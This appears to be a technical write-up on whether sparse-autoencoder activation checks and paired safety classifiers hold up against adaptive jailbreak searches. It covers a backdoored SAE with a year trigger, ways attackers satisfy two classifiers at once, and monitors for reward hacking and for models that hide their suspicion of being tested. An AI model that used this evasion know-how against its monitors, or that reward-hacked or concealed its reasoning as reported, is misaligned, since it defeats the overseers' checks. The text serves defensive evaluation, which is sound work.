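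A second, independently trained SAE would decompose the same activation differently, so a text that exploits a quirk of one encoder probably won't match on the other. But the two may share gaps, since Engels and colleagues found that large and small SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly. And if the text produces an activation close to the tested one in most respects, both SAEs will correctly show a match, even if the remaining difference changes the model's behavior. Each added SAE also rejects more harmless text. If each one independently passes 80% of harmless paraphrases, two together pass 64%.

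### Verifying the SAE's origin

All of these checks assume that the SAE file is the one the tester thinks it is. Ahlers and colleagues argue that people should treat SAEs as security-sensitive components, because the SAEs they altered looked normal on most standard quality tests.

A tester can use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, to check whether an SAE file is the one the publisher released or the one that produced the tested profiles. This takes almost no compute, but it can't show that the publisher was honest. To check that, the tester can compare the model's behavior with and without the SAE, although a change triggered only by a rare cue could go unnoticed. Training a new SAE from scratch avoids relying on the publisher but takes much more compute.

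### Running the model on the reconstruction

Instead of measuring the residual, a developer can discard it. The SAE's output $\hat{h}$ replaces the activation $h$ at one layer, and later layers never receive $e$. If this happens at all $n$ positions, the prediction of the next token is

$$G(W_{dec}z_1 + b_{dec},\ \ldots,\ W_{dec}z_n + b_{dec}),$$

where $G$ stands for the later layers and $z_1$ to $z_n$ are the codes. Nothing else about the input enters the formula, so two inputs with the same codes at every position get the same prediction. In the three-feature example, both activations become $(2, 1, 0)$, and a later layer that computes $10h_3$ gets zero from each.

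The guarantee fails if the residual is added back, as some experiments do to keep the model working normally, because this restores $h$. It also fails if activations are replaced at only some positions, because later layers can still read the full activations at the others. Layers below the SAE keep their original activations, so the two inputs may produce different codes at the next token, and the tester has to compare them again. The guarantee covers only exact matches. If a pass mark of 0.6 allows 12 unfamiliar features, the decoder includes all 12 in its reconstruction.

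*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, released in April 2026, does drop the residual. Its headline result is up to a fivefold reduction in jailbreak success, the rate at which adversarial text gets a harmful answer. For a gradient-guided search, the median rate across six models fell from 55.0% to 19.05%, though the results were uneven across models.

| Model | Ordinary model attacked | SAE inserted, text optimized for the ordinary model | SAE inserted, text optimized for the modified model |
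|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.2% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.3% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.8% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

On Gemma 2 9B, about two fifths of the apparent protection came from testing with text optimized for a different target. When the search took the SAE into account, the attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 38.1%.

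The Llama rows are odd in the opposite direction, because text optimized for the modified model did worse on it than text optimized for the ordinary one. Successful inputs existed, but the search on the modified model, which should have found them most easily, missed them. The study found that, with the SAE in place, successive gradients on Llama 3.1 8B pointed in more similar directions and the search stalled at a worse score, which may explain the result. The researchers argue that this isn't gradient masking, a known failure in which a defense only hides the information a search needs, because gradients still pass through the SAE. But usable gradients can still guide a search poorly, and a different search might do better. If an attacker uses whichever text works better on each model, the median is 23.2%, compared with 53.2% for the same six ordinary models, a little over a twofold reduction.

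The median success rate of a search that doesn't use gradients also fell, from 19.35% to 9.7%, though on Llama 3.1 8B the rate rose from 12.4% to 17.0%. The success rate of ready-made jailbreak prompts, which had not been optimized for these models, fell from 23.2% to 16.0% when measured with one classifier and only from 44.8% to 41.4% with another.

Inserting an SAE can badly damage a model's ordinary performance. Llama 3.1 8B solved 67.6% of Ahlers and colleagues' programming tasks by itself, but a median of 20.1% across layers with an unmodified SAE inserted. They replaced activations only from the last prompt token onward, so replacing them throughout the prompt might reduce performance further. Other SAEs may do less harm. The April study judged side effects by how often models answered plain harmful requests, which doesn't measure how well they still do useful work. Some of the fall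 in jailbreak success could come from the same damage, since a model that writes worse programs may also write worse instructions for making a weapon.

A tester can avoid that loss of quality for users by answering from the ordinary model and running the reconstructed version alongside it as a check. This doubles much of the computation. With an SAE as damaging as the one for Llama, the two versions' outputs would also often differ on harmless programming requests.

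### Disagreement between classifiers

A second check helps only if an attacker can't satisfy both checks at once. The best figures on this come from text classifiers that score how harmful a prompt is, without using SAEs or comparing activations. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, June 2026) tested 49 harmful prompts that an automated search had altered until one classifier scored them as safe. A second classifier, which the search had not targeted, gave scores different enough to flag 37 of them. The best alternative flagged 46.

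An attacker who knows about the second classifier does better. With full access to two classifiers from the same family, the search got both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts. Leong also studied an attacker who is penalized for disagreement. The result follows from a simple objective. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two classifiers' scores, and suppose the attacker minimizes

$$p + \lambda(q - p)^2.$$

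If $q$ is fixed, lowering $p$ helps the attack only until the gap $q - p$ reaches $1/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 2$, this limit is 0.25, which matches the median gap at which Leong's attacks stalled. The stall blocked the attack on 70% of prompts for one pair of classifiers but only 30% for another, so a tester can't assume that a result from one pair holds for others.

Checking for disagreement also fails when both classifiers give the same reading. It flagged one of 50 prompts that both classifiers already judged harmful. This is harmless if the first classifier blocks those prompts anyway, but it means disagreement can't replace the original alarm. For SAEs, the corresponding case is a text that matches the tested profile under both dictionaries.

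Leong found no strong evidence that differences in architecture explain why a second classifier helps, although a comparison of four models could easily miss an effect. Choosing two SAEs of different types may therefore be less useful than measuring how often both SAEs in a given pair detect the same attack.

### Evaluating the test under search

Tramèr found that most designers of image detectors had tried only attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. An evaluation of an overlap test should include a search designed using the pass mark and every added check.

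The tester has to define changed behavior before searching for adversarial inputs, because the choice of measure can affect the result more than anything else. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that ready-made jailbreak prompts had an average success rate against the ordinary models of 23% by one classifier, 45% by another and 96% by a rule that checked for refusal phrases. A tester who chose the measure after the search could report very different results from the same outputs.

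The search then looks for inputs that keep the overlap high while the behavior changes. For a tested input $t$ and a search budget $b$, such as a number of candidate texts, the figure to report is

$$O(b) = \max\{\text{overlap}(x, t)\},$$

taken over all inputs $x$ that the search has tried within the budget and on which the behavior has changed. It can only rise as the budget grows. Suppose $O(b)$ is 0.45 after 1,000 candidates, 0.52 after 10,000 and 0.59 after 100,000. No input has passed a mark of 0.6, but the trend suggests that one soon will. A single figure from the largest search would hide this.

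Short searches can understate how well adversarial text transfers between models. In the April study, text optimized against the Llama model with the SAE inserted also worked on the ordinary model for 24% of 50 prompts after 500 search steps, and for 64% after 1,500. Text optimized against the ordinary model worked on the model with the SAE 34% of the time, and longer searches did not raise that rate. The study does not report how often a longer search against the model with the SAE succeeds on that same model, which is the case that matters most to a defender.

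Testers should run a random search with the same number of candidates as the guided one, to show how much of the match comes from trying many inputs. They should also confirm that the guided search can find a known failure, such as the one in Ahlers and colleagues' year-dependent SAE, where changing 2023 to 2024 in the prompt switches on the unwanted behavior. If the search misses that one-digit change, its failure to find adversarial inputs elsewhere is weak evidence that none exist.

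A null result can arise in two ways, and the tester should record which one occurred. The search may never have reached a high overlap, which suggests that the profile is hard to imitate, at least for this search. Or it may have found many inputs above the pass mark, and the model behaved on all of them as it had in the test. The second result is better because it supports the premise that similar profiles lead to similar behavior, even in a search designed to find counterexamples.

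Finding no failures in a random sample of matching inputs, or in a guided search, doesn't prove that no mimicking input exists. The random sample can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but the guided search can't, because it doesn't choose inputs at random. Its null result applies only to the methods, access and budget the tester used, on one model with one SAE, and a better search could still find a mimicking input.

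### Monitors in use in late 2026

Companies' published accounts of activation monitors mostly describe using them to detect particular problems, rather than to clear inputs that resemble tested ones. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors it runs in production, but aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Lindsey says part of the motivation is that newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

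*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool of this kind from Anthropic. One language model turns an activation into a short description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so.

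The intermediate text replaces an SAE's list of features, and it also leaves a residual. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, so two activations could share a description and still differ considerably. Descriptions usually get the theme right but can contain false details, such as the name of a king who does not appear in the input. Some evidence suggests that they reflect states the model uses. When the researchers changed the planned rhyme in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse" and steered the model accordingly, the rhyme changed about half the time.

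Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that its monitors work. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts across three leading open models and three benchmarks, using a broad definition that includes copying a memorized solution after being told not to. The researchers found a direction in the activations by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples. On internet text, the same direction responded to passages about cheating and Goodhart's law, which suggests that it represents something more general than bad code. Probes for this signal caught hacks that a language model reading the written reasoning missed, and they worked on data well beyond their training set.

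Neither source offers evidence from tests against adaptive adversaries. Lindsey's update sets out research priorities, and the main findings Goodfire lists concern accuracy and generalization. A probe that works on new kinds of data may still fail on data optimized against it. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), many monitoring techniques are new, and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

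Smaller studies disagree about how much activations add. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, used linear classifiers on SAE features to flag reward hacking while a model was still writing its answer. In *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, which tested a model with half a billion parameters, probes were nearly perfect, but so were simple checks of the output. The model had learned only crude hacks, which are easy to see in the text. For agents that act over many steps, *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* concludes that a monitor needs information about the agent's situation as well as activation signals.

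One precaution does address the risk that a model learns to evade its monitor. In separate work on reducing hallucinations, Goodfire trained a model with rewards from probes that ran on a frozen copy of it. The model in training can't raise its reward by changing its own activations, because the probes read only the frozen copy's activations as that copy processes the model's text. An overlap test could likewise use a frozen copy of the model originally tested. However, the profile would then show how the old model represents the text, while the new model could be computing something else. The new model could also still learn to write text that produces a familiar profile in the frozen copy.
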